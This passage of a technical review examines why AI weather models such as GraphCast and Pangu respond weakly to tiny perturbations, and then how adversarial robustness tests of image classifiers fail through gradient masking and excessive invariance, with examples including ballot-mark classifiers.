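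For Lorenz 96, the researchers solved the true equations at 32-bit and 64-bit precision and found no noticeable difference, so rounding doesn't explain why the equations and the slow-variable networks behave so differently.

### Other networks tested against known exponents

Researchers have for years compared networks with the known Lyapunov exponents of chaotic systems, usually with encouraging results for the largest exponent. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) used reservoir computing, in which training adjusts only the output weights of a fixed random network. The method recovered many positive and negative exponents of a system with many variables. For the 1963 Lorenz equations, it was accurate for the positive and zero exponents but less so for the strongly negative one. *Neural Networks as Geometric Chaotic Maps* (2019)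 used feedforward networks and found that they were "as chaotic as" the true system over short and long times.

Park and colleagues found larger errors when they extended their comparison of training methods beyond the Lorenz equations. The largest exponents were:

| System | True value | Network trained on values | Network trained on values and Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 1963, 3 variables | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
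| Rössler, 3 variables | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.061 |
| Hyperchaotic system, 4 variables | 4.00 | 4.14 | 4.38 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 127 variables | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The network for the Rössler system showed almost no chaos. The network trained on values from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular patterns such as those in a flame front, underestimated the growth rate by almost half. These networks received every variable at short time steps, so complete data do not guarantee the right sensitivity. Park and colleagues used only 3,000 to 10,000 training points for these systems, compared with 9 million in the Lorenz 96 study, which may partly explain why complete data worked so much better in the Lorenz 96 study.

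Training on longer stretches of the future helped. For the Lorenz equations, the most negative exponent should be about −14.5. One of Park and colleagues' networks reached −5.5 when they trained it on 10 steps at a time and −9.9 with 50 steps. The improvement had largely stopped by 40 steps, and the positive exponent had become slightly too high.

Randomness inside a model also complicates the test. Park and colleagues trained another model that adds a little noise at each moment. Its largest exponent was 0.84 with the noise on, close to the true value, but −0.44 with the noise off, which would mean that nearby runs come together. They used a different numerical method for each case, so the noise may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a tester should report whether a model's randomness was switched on.

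A network can also have the right slopes at its training points and the wrong ones in between. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, address this by adding small random shifts to the training states and comparing the true and learned Jacobians there. If J is the Jacobian, H the table of its own rates of change and η the typical size of a shift, the average squared mismatch at the shifted points is approximately

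(mismatch in J at the original point)² + η² × (mismatch in H at the original point)²

The approximation holds when η is small and the mismatch in J is already small. Training on this quantity therefore corrects how the slopes vary from place to place without having to calculate H.

Kang and colleagues trained five networks with each method on the 1963 Lorenz equations, starting from different random weights. Four of the five networks trained to match H directly produced some runs with wildly wrong Lyapunov exponents. Their own method produced no such runs in 5,000. A perturbation test that used a single starting state could easily miss such rare failures.

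Kang and colleagues in effect train on a perturbation test, which requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and supply its Jacobian. Historical weather records contain no pairs of days that differ only by a tiny known change. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* reports that the growth rates of different perturbations in Pangu settled towards a common value over seven days. That value may well characterise Pangu, but there is no known exponent for the atmosphere to compare it with.

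### What causes the missing sensitivity

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the missing butterfly effect: the network's architecture, a loss that rewards averaging, errors in the training data, and coarse-graining.

Architecture is the least likely explanation for a lack of rapid error growth. In Lorenz 96, the same architecture either had rapid error growth or lacked it, depending on the data. In PlaSim, a transformer, a diffusion model and a network that works on wave patterns all lacked it. These results agree with Selz and Craig's comparison of designs.

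Selz and Craig favour an explanation that combines data errors with averaging. The errors in the training analyses are much larger than the test perturbations, so two inputs that differ only by such a perturbation are compatible with almost the same set of true states. A network trained to minimise squared error should predict the average outcome of that set, so its predictions for the two inputs should be almost identical. On this account, even a perfectly trained network would respond weakly to the perturbation.

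Hassanzadeh and colleagues object that their networks lacked the butterfly effect even though the PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data came straight from simulations and had no analysis errors. The original PlaSim simulator had the effect, so the sensitivity was lost somewhere between the simulator and the network. This is strong evidence that the effect can be missing without analysis errors.

None of the twelve Lorenz 96 networks had noisy training data, so their results are not evidence that errors in the training data are harmless. Ko and colleagues gave their networks every variable of three small chaotic systems but added noise of 1%, 5% or 10% to the training data. As the noise rose, conventionally trained networks reproduced the Lyapunov exponents less accurately, especially the negative ones. Those systems have no separate fast scale, so they could not show a butterfly effect, but they show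 that errors in otherwise complete data can distort a network's sensitivity. Training Lorenz 96 networks on all 264 variables with added noise, and checking whether the rapid growth remains, would test Selz and Craig's explanation directly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also argue that averaging is not the main cause, because networks trained on squared error did show rapid growth when they had complete data. This shows that squared error alone does not prevent rapid growth. But with complete data, each input has only one correct next state, so there is nothing to average over. When the fast variables are missing, the same input can lead to many next states, and squared error is minimized by predicting their mean. The loss could therefore still contribute to the effect of coarse-graining, and the experiment cannot measure that contribution because every network used the same loss.

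The PlaSim diffusion model is better evidence on this point because it samples one possible outcome instead of predicting the mean. It still lacked the butterfly effect when the researchers gave every ensemble member the same random numbers. This is probably because the input lacks small-scale information, so the model can represent the effects of that information only as random variation. Fixing the random numbers removes that variation from the test.

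Coarse-graining is the best-supported explanation for the missing sensitivity in Lorenz 96, where adding the missing variables restored it. The evidence is weaker for real weather models, because ERA5 has no finer spatial detail to add and the Pangu comparison changes only the time step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with high-resolution global simulators, whose output researchers could coarsen in stages.

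In both accounts, the training data leave the small-scale state of the atmosphere undetermined, but the accounts differ on what might fix the problem. Selz and Craig suggest training a probabilistic model on simulated ensembles that start from tiny perturbations, though they expect this to work only for the perturbation size used in training. If coarse-graining is the main cause, removing analysis errors alone will not be enough. The PlaSim networks learned from error-free simulator output at steps of 6 or 24 hours and still lacked the effect.

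## Whether forecast accuracy shows that the flat response is correct

AI weather models often beat physics-based models in everyday forecasting. Their accuracy may mean that their sensitivity is also right, and that the atmosphere amplifies tiny errors more slowly than the physics-based models do.

The accuracy of operational forecasts is weak evidence that the flat response is correct, because these forecasts start from errors too large to show how a model responds to tiny ones. A model could respond to tiny errors in a completely wrong way and still score just as well. In Lorenz 96, the networks with the wrong sensitivity even made the better forecasts.

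Vonich and Hakim searched for starting states from which GraphCast could follow the real weather for weeks, and found them for every date they tried. Their argument is stronger because it does not rest on everyday forecasts.

### How the search works

A computer can differentiate GraphCast from end to end, so it can calculate how a small change in any input number would alter the forecast error days later. The search has five steps:

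1. Run GraphCast for two days from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere.
2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 every six hours, and combine the differences into one number, the loss L (a weighted mean squared error).
3. Work backwards through all the forecast steps to find ∂L/∂x, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the starting state x.
4. Move the starting state slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the rule is x_new = x − η ∂L/∂x, where η is a small step size.
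5. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved state.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, and stopped at 14 days. Longer searches need finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers can represent, so they used 64-bit numbers to extend the search to 32 days for 61 of the dates.

Squared error at ten days fell by an average of 86% compared with forecasts from the original ERA5 states. The reductions ranged from 77% to 91%, so the average did not depend on a few favorable dates. The forecasts from the 32-day searches stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and kept a statistically detectable advantage until day 33. Blurring did not explain the gain. Twelve searches with MERRA-2, a different record of past weather, gave similar results, so GraphCast's training on ERA5 did not explain it either.

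Vonich and Hakim argue that if errors in storm clouds ruin the large-scale forecast within about two weeks, no starting state should produce a skillful forecast at 30 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, so AI models lose little accuracy by missing the rapid growth of those errors.

### Why one good starting state is not proof of predictability

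The search for starting states used the weather being forecast, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody can yet find such states in real time. The inference also has a problem, because Lorenz's limit concerns how fast nearby states drift apart and does not rule out a state that leads to the right outcome. In a perfect simulator with the butterfly effect, the exact starting state would give a perfect forecast at any range.

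With hindsight, a search can make even a simple chaotic rule match random events. Suppose the rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step, and drops the whole-number part. Each number counts as "heads" if it is below 0.5 and "tails" otherwise. Starting from 0.375, the rule gives 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, or heads, tails, tails, heads. For any series of real coin tosses, some starting number reproduces it exactly, and for 30 tosses that number needs about nine decimal places. This does not make coin tosses predictable 30 throws ahead. The match is possible because the rule is so sensitive that a tiny change to the starting number can produce any later sequence. GraphCast's errors also double about once a day, so an adjustment of one part in a billion could have a large effect by day 30.

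Matching the weather with GraphCast was much harder than matching coin tosses. In the longest searches, Vonich and Hakim adjusted two atmospheric states to match 128 later ones, which gives about 64 target values for every adjustable number. Many of those values are strongly correlated, so they amount to fewer than 64 independent constraints, but they still limit the search. The adjustments were also no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere. The coin example shows only that success in such a search cannot establish predictability by itself, not that this search merely fitted the answers.

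Nearly all of the 30-day skill also lies inside the 32-day period that the search fitted. The 14-day searches allow a check on later weather, and the adjusted forecasts kept an advantage until about day 30. This is weak evidence that the state on day 0 was right, because a forecast that the search has forced close to the real weather on day 14 will stay close for a while, just as a new forecast started on day 14 would.

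### Correcting the atmosphere or correcting the model

An adjusted initial state can improve a forecast either because it is closer to the real atmosphere or because its small errors cancel errors the model makes later.

Some of the adjustments look like real corrections. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But when Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by only 1% to 2%. Almost all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date, which are much harder to check.

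The researchers also gave the 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its squared error fell by 21% at four days, where the benefit peaked, and some of its forecasts got worse. GraphCast's error fell by 62% at four days and 86% at ten, and the four-day figure is the fair comparison. If the search had only corrected errors in ERA5, Pangu should have gained nearly as much as GraphCast, so the gap suggests that much of the adjustment was specific to GraphCast. However, Pangu was at some disadvantage because it accepts only one of the two adjusted states, takes no vertical wind as input and uses a finer grid, so the researchers had to interpolate.

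In their earlier study of one event, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the adjusted states helped Pangu about as much as they helped GraphCast. Model error therefore seemed unimportant, but that result did not hold in the larger sample.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the ERA5 starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead, fitting a separate correction to each of 36 dates in 2017. A correction with 90,112 parameters, equal to about 0.25% of the number of weights in GraphCast, cut the ten-day error by 86%. One with only 1,536 parameters cut it by 71%. One can therefore get the same improvement by assuming that the starting state is perfect and the model is wrong. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted both together, the total gain stayed between 74% and 80% however they divided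 the correction between the starting state and the weights.

They then used Pangu as a referee. The search could change the starting state only when the change improved both models' forecasts, and it had to put any other improvement into GraphCast's weights. The table gives the average reduction in root-mean-square error over ten days, measured on the pressure pattern at a height of about 5.5 kilometres:

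| What the search adjusted | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, for GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with Pangu as referee | 31% | 21% |
| The refereed state plus GraphCast's weights | 75% | does not apply |

GraphCast's gain from correcting the starting state fell by more than half when the correction also had to work for Pangu. Some of the correction is probably real, since Pangu has a different design and also benefited. This is not proof, because both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its errors. The corrections to the weights are also hard to interpret. Without the matching starting state, they improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse on the fifth, so they may be partly overfitting.

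Vonich and Hakim now say these results raise doubt about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day skill as a sign of longer predictability. They do not know at what point meaningful correction becomes overfitting. Their original result still shows that GraphCast can track real large-scale weather for a month from a suitable initial state, but it is no longer good evidence that the atmosphere lacks the butterfly effect.

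### What a physics-based model could settle

A stronger test would start a physics-based model from the adjusted states. Such a model shares fewer of GraphCast's faults than Pangu does, so clearly better forecasts over about the first week would be good evidence that the states are closer to the real atmosphere. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the adjusted states are on a one-degree grid and lack the fine detail that a high-resolution model needs.

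Even a successful run could show that the starting states are better without showing that the simulator's error growth is wrong. A simulator with the butterfly effect would lose its forecast skill after two or three weeks from almost any starting state, so it could not confirm skill at 30 days even if the real atmosphere allows it.

Vonich and Hakim left this test to future work, and nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers could also check the adjusted states against observations that ERA5 did not use, which would not depend on any forecast model.

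### Two responses to the accuracy argument

Selz and Craig, who trust conventional models more on this question, also worry more broadly that AI and conventional models can forecast about equally well yet lead to fundamentally different conclusions about how the atmosphere works. AI models take little compute to run and are easy to differentiate, so researchers may increasingly use them for studies that nobody can check against a conventional model or observations. The 32-day search is close to being such a study, because few physics-based models can be used to repeat it.

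Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that whether the missing butterfly effect is an advantage or a flaw depends on the model's purpose. On their account, AI models learn the average influence of small, fast processes on large weather systems without inheriting the rapid error growth those processes cause. This helps with forecasts several days ahead, but it is a flaw in a model meant to represent the atmosphere's physics, and they expect it to matter most in long climate simulations. They compare it to how modellers removed sound waves from the equations of many weather models, but note that sound waves matter little for weather, whereas small-scale processes matter a great deal.

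If they are right, the incomplete, coarse-grained training data cause both the forecast accuracy and the flat growth rate, so the accuracy is not evidence that the growth rate is flat in the real atmosphere.

### Where the missing growth might do harm

If the missing sensitivity matters in practice, it should cause some forecasts to fail. Researchers have suggested several places to look, but nobody has traced a failure in any of them to missing error growth.

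Record-breaking weather is the best-studied case. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 to define a record for every place and calendar month. They then examined the records broken in 2020, including 162,751 for heat, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast, Pangu and FuXi did well in general, but on heat, cold and wind records they did worse than the European centre's high-resolution model at almost all lead times. The more a record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation beyond the training data rather than to slow error growth.

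Part of this pattern would appear even in an ideal forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict 40, so if we examine only the days that reached 42, its forecast will always be two degrees too low. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object on these grounds to comparing such forecasts with a single physics-based run, which does not average over possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by also comparing cases selected using the forecasts instead of the observations, and the physics-based model still did better.

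Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every member of the European centre's physics-based ensemble. The figure was 11% to 21% for the operational version of GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to a similar level, although the AI models still scored better on extremes overall. GenCast is one of the models in which Selz and Craig found no physical butterfly effect, so a model can evidently forecast record heat well up to five days ahead without one.

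Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found much the same for heat, mostly the same for cold, and mixed results for wind. They also repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a coarser grid. For temperature, changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of the AI and physics-based models. For wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after the same statistical recalibration of every model, AI forecasts were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

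The evidence that AI models generally fail on temperature records is therefore weak. A general failure on wind is more plausible, but averaging also smooths out sharp wind peaks, so a wind deficit is not specific evidence of slow error growth.

The best evidence suggests that AI models forecast unprecedented cyclones poorly because of their training data. A 2025 *PNAS* study by Sun and colleagues tested whether AI models can predict tropical cyclones stronger than any they have seen. As Zhang and colleagues describe this line of work, the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such events. Without them, it failed to extrapolate from weaker storms, which could happen even in a model with perfectly realistic error growth. Sun and Hassanzadeh worked on both the cyclone study and the Lorenz 96 experiments. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask, but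 don't answer, whether the physics missing from coarse-grained data contributes to such failures. Answering that would require changing a network's error growth while keeping the extreme events in its training data the same.

Baño-Medina and colleagues studied sensitivity more directly in 2025, using the European windstorm Xynthia. Selz and Craig cite that study to support their view that most AI models can reproduce the fastest-growing large-scale errors, which matter most in today's forecasts. The study therefore gives reason to expect little harm in ordinary use, but it does not show that AI models handle tiny errors in storm clouds correctly. Selz and Craig did not test this point themselves. They suggest that the missing growth could matter when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes and turns into a different kind of storm, because small errors may then spread to large scales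 unusually fast.

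## Image classifiers under growing perturbations

People who test image classifiers can use human labels as their reference, and they usually want a flat response. A flat response is hard to confirm because a picture has thousands of pixels and nobody can try every small change.

Random changes to an image are unlikely to reveal rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Testers therefore search for harmful changes deliberately. This search is called an attack, and a harmful input it finds is called an adversarial example. Most attacks calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the network's error fastest. They then change the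 image in that direction, usually in many small steps.

### Accuracy against perturbation budget

An attack has a budget ε, the largest perturbation it may use. Depending on the norm, this limits the change to any single pixel, the number of changed pixels or the overall distance between the two pictures. If f is the classifier and y the original label of a picture x, the robust accuracy is

A(ε) = share of test pictures for which f(x + Δ) = y for every change Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

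A classifier's accuracy under the strongest allowed attack cannot rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. With an unlimited budget, accuracy falls to zero, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, unless the classifier gives the same answer to every picture.

Robustness becomes impossible well before the perturbation budget is unlimited. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel can turn every test picture the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For handwritten digits, Carlini and colleagues point out that the typical overall distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance can't be right.

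Testers cannot measure A(ε) directly, so they estimate it as the share of pictures on which their attack fails. This share is at least as high as the true value and may be much higher. If the measured curve stays flat even at budgets large enough to turn a picture into any other, the attack has failed, and the curve is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

### Checks for a failed attack

By 2019, researchers had shown that most published defences against adversarial examples rested on faulty or incomplete tests. Carlini and colleagues responded with a checklist based on faults they had seen. The main checks on the attack itself are:

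| Expected result | Likely problem if the result differs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy never rises as the budget grows | The attack gets stuck at larger budgets |
| Accuracy reaches zero with an unlimited budget | The tester has applied the attack incorrectly, or the gradients are useless |
| Many small steps do at least as well as one large step | The step size is wrong, or the attack has a fault |
| Doubling the number of steps finds no more errors | The search stopped too early |
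| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't | Gradient masking |
| A direct attack beats adversarial examples made for a similar, undefended network | Gradient masking |
| The attack beats random noise of the same size | The search misses errors that are easy to find |
| The attack succeeds on a randomised network once its random numbers are fixed | Something other than the randomness is blocking the attack |
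| The attack succeeds once the tester removes the defence | Another component is blocking the attack |

Carlini and colleagues emphasise above all studying each defence and designing an attack to defeat it, because standard attacks were tuned on older defences and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons.

They also recommend combining attacks picture by picture. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, either attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 60%. The combined robust accuracy is at most 60% if both attacks succeed on the same 40 pictures, but at most 20% if the two groups do not overlap.

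The authors call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and later measurements support this. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran an unlimited gradient-based attack, which should reduce accuracy to 0%, on 11 published defences. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy and so failed the check, while Feature Scatter fell to 0% and passed. Yet at a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a common choice for colour photographs, Feature Scatter scored 67.5% against the same attack and only 39% against a stronger set of attacks, so a defence can pass the check even when its measured accuracy at smaller budgets is far too high.

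### How gradients become useless

Gradient masking can arise in several ways. One is saturation. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes,

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)), and p₂ = 1 − p₁

If class 1 is correct, the usual loss is −ln p₁, and its slopes with respect to the two scores are p₁ − 1 and p₂. Both shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in class 1. In exact arithmetic they never reach zero, and even a tiny gradient would be enough for an attack, which uses only the gradient's direction.

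Computers round numbers, however, and in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of this rounding in a classifier of pen marks. One mark had scores of 49.218 and −48.582, which makes p₂ about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is too small for the 32-bit format to store at full precision, and the computer returned exactly 0 for p₂ and exactly 1 for p₁. Both slopes were then exactly zero. The gradient at each pixel is a sum of these slopes multiplied by other numbers, so it was also zero everywhere, and the attack had no direction to follow. A similar-looking mark had scores of 18.516 and −18.059. Its p₂ was about 10⁻¹⁶, which the format can store, so the gradient remained nonzero.

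The remedy in this case is to attack the difference between the raw scores, z₁ − z₂, because its slopes with respect to z₁ and z₂ are 1 and −1 however confident the classifier is.

Gradients also vanish when a network includes a step without a useful slope. Suppose the network first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Moving a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing, so the slope is zero, although moving it to 0.51 would turn it white. To get around this, testers can keep the real step when they run the network and substitute a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient.

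In other networks the gradient is large but misleading. Gomes examined a network trained to resist one-step attacks of size 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on unaltered pictures and 88.5% under such an attack, so the attack apparently made the pictures easier to classify. An attack with many small steps reduced the accuracy to 0%. In networks with masked gradients, the loss typically rose steeply close to each picture and then fell again, so one long step in the direction of the gradient overshot the region where the loss was high.

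### A flat curve for ballot marks

Until recently, researchers had mostly found gradient masking in networks with some defence against attacks, but Mahmood and colleagues found it in ordinary classifiers. They trained six models to decide whether a voter had filled in the small oval next to a candidate's name. None of the models came from voting machines.

The researchers used two greyscale training sets. One had 42,679 images of clearly blank or clearly filled ovals. The other added 423,703 artificial borderline marks. They attacked each model on 500 blank and 500 filled ovals that it had classified correctly, first with the usual loss and then with the difference between raw scores. The table gives the accuracy that remained for three of the networks, with the budget as the largest change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255:

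| Network and training set | Loss in the attack | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Usual | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
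| VGG-16, borderline marks added | Usual | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, borderline marks added | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255, the attacker can set every pixel to any value, so true 100% accuracy is impossible. The rounding described above caused the apparent 100% accuracy. In a separate test of ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 clear images.

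The flat curve was still right at small budgets, since the corrected attack also found no errors in this network up to a budget of 8. An impossible value at 255 shows that the original attack failed there, but a tester has to repair the attack to learn how much of the rest of the curve is wrong.

For ResNet-20 with borderline marks, almost the whole curve was wrong. Under the usual attack, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew, which is impossible in a correct curve. The corrected attack reduced accuracy to zero even at a budget of 4. The VGG-16 curve shows why the horizontal axis has to extend so far. It fell to zero at 64 and would have looked normal if the test had stopped there, although the figures at smaller budgets were almost correct.

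Errors at small perturbation budgets matter most in practice. Mahmood and colleagues considered on-screen changes of up to 8 imperceptible. They calculated that misreading a tenth of the ovals left blank could reverse a race with a 2% margin if enough voters skip it. But printing and scanning destroyed much of the harmful signal, and several networks that failed on screen resisted printed attacks at imperceptible sizes.

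In a second recent case, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested a defence that compresses and restores each picture before the classifier labels it, which should remove faint harmful patterns. With one compression method, called Hyperprior, accuracy was 79.2% on unaltered pictures and still 77.8% at a budget of 16/255, even after 400 attack steps. The researchers then replaced the gradients that passed through the compression step with random numbers and got nearly the same curve, so the real gradients had been no more useful than noise. When they calculated gradients through a separate network trained to imitate the compression, accuracy fell to 0.02% at 8/255.

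The same study argues that compression methods which restore realistic detail give some real protection. Under 400 attack steps, accuracy with the most thoroughly tested of these methods fell steadily from 62% to 1.3% as the perturbation budget grew to 16/255, as expected. But the measured accuracy depended heavily on the number of attack steps. At 8/255, it was 24.4% after 10 steps, 7.5% after 200 and 6.5% after 400. Since accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, even 6.5% probably overstates the protection.

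### Keeping the answer when the class has changed

All these tests count a change of answer as an error, so they cannot detect excessive invariance, where a classifier keeps its answer when it should have changed it. Tramèr and colleagues write this fault and its opposite as formulas. In these formulas, O(x) is the oracle's (human) label for a picture x, or ⊥ if people can't label it. Both formulas start from a picture that the classifier f labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x).

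A sensitivity-based adversarial example is a picture x* with

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

on the assumption that a change this small leaves the true label as it was. An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture x* with

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Invariance-based examples also need a size limit. Without one, any photograph of a dog that the classifier mistakes for a cat would count as an invariance-based example for every photograph of a cat.

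The idea predates this definition. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that they could run backwards. For each picture, it produced one score per class and a long list of leftover numbers that played no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one picture with the leftover numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new picture. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could change what a picture showed without altering any of the class probabilities.

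The network's error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet was close to those of common networks at the time, and a gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network, so the effect was not peculiar to a weak or unusual one.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. To test this, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, at a position that revealed the label. Their network made no errors on the training set but misclassified 57% of test digits without the pixel. Penalising the network for leaving information about the label in the outputs it didn't use for classification cut this to 35%.

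Such a fault can appear as excessive invariance or excessive sensitivity, depending on the baseline. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considered a classifier trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier was almost perfect on test data, even though it ignored 10 of the coordinates.

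An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase the coordinates the classifier ignores until the point lies on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere and shrink the coordinates the classifier uses while increasing the ignored ones to keep the point on that sphere. The classifier then wrongly places the point on the inner sphere. The classifier would pass a test that used only the usual kind of attack and started only from the inner sphere.

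### Human labels for altered digits

The 2019 study also collected the first human labels for such images, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment in 2020. An automated procedure took a test digit and looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image as closely as the perturbation budget permitted.

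The researchers made 100 such images for each kind of budget and showed them to 40 people, mixed with ordinary digits. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of its viewers agreed on a new label. For the ordinary digits, all viewers gave the same label to 98 out of 100. The alterations succeeded for 55% of images when the procedure changed a small number of pixels (about 26 on average), 21% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and 37% when the limit was 0.4.

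The next table shows how often three networks agreed with the new human label on the successful images:

| Type of alteration | Undefended network | Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | Trained against changes of up to 2 in overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 19% |

Networks trained for robustness kept the old label more often. Their excessive invariance extended beyond the alterations they had been trained to resist, to some that were larger or of a different kind.

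The row for 0.3 is the weakest evidence because it rests on about 21 images, and the undefended network also scored 0% at 0.3 in the 2019 version of the experiment. Tramèr and colleagues got more convincing results from a separate series of networks, which they trained against steadily larger changes. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

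The classifier with the mathematical certificate agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited digits but did better on the automated ones. On all 100 images with a limit of 0.4, including those whose label had not changed, it agreed with people 63% of the time and gave the original label 96% of the time.

### How robustness training can teach a network to ignore the class

In robustness training, the trainer fixes a radius ε and penalises the network whenever a change within that radius alters its answer, regardless of what the altered picture shows. If the radius is larger than the smallest change that turns a picture of one class into a picture of another, the network learns to give the old label to pictures of the new class.

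One might expect this to ruin accuracy on ordinary test pictures. A small example, simplified from one by Tramèr and colleagues, shows why it need not. Suppose two numbers describe each picture:

- a is the shape, and is +0.5 or −0.5. People decide the class by its sign.
- b is an incidental feature, such as the amount of ink, and is +1 or −1. In 98% of the pictures collected for training and testing, its sign matches the sign of a.

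Two pictures that differ only in shape are 1 apart, so half the distance between the classes is 0.5. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to the radius. Two simple rules then perform as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, radius 0.4 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.8 | Agreement with people after a shift of 0.6 that reverses a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sign of a | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
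| Use the sign of b | 98% | 98% | 98% | 2% |

With a radius of 0.4, training favours the correct rule. With a radius of 0.8, the correct rule scores zero, because an attacker can move *a* from 0.5 to −0.3. This changes the true class, and the rule's output correctly changes with it, but the test counts the change as an error. Training therefore favours the incidental feature, and the network's output no longer depends on the shape, though its test accuracy drops by only two points.

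Without b, no rule could do well at a radius of 0.8, and the trainer would notice that something was wrong. Incidental features cause trouble when they are both predictive and hard to alter. Tramèr and colleagues give a likely example from the digit images, where the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. This count is a poor definition of an 8, but most pixels in these images are almost pure black or white, so changes of up to 0.4 rarely alter it.

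The network that first turns every pixel black or white has the same weakness. It is genuinely robust to nearly all changes below 0.5 per pixel. But Jacobsen and colleagues made two images that people read as a 1 and a 4. The images became identical after this step, so the network had to give both the same label.

### Smaller radii and data augmentation

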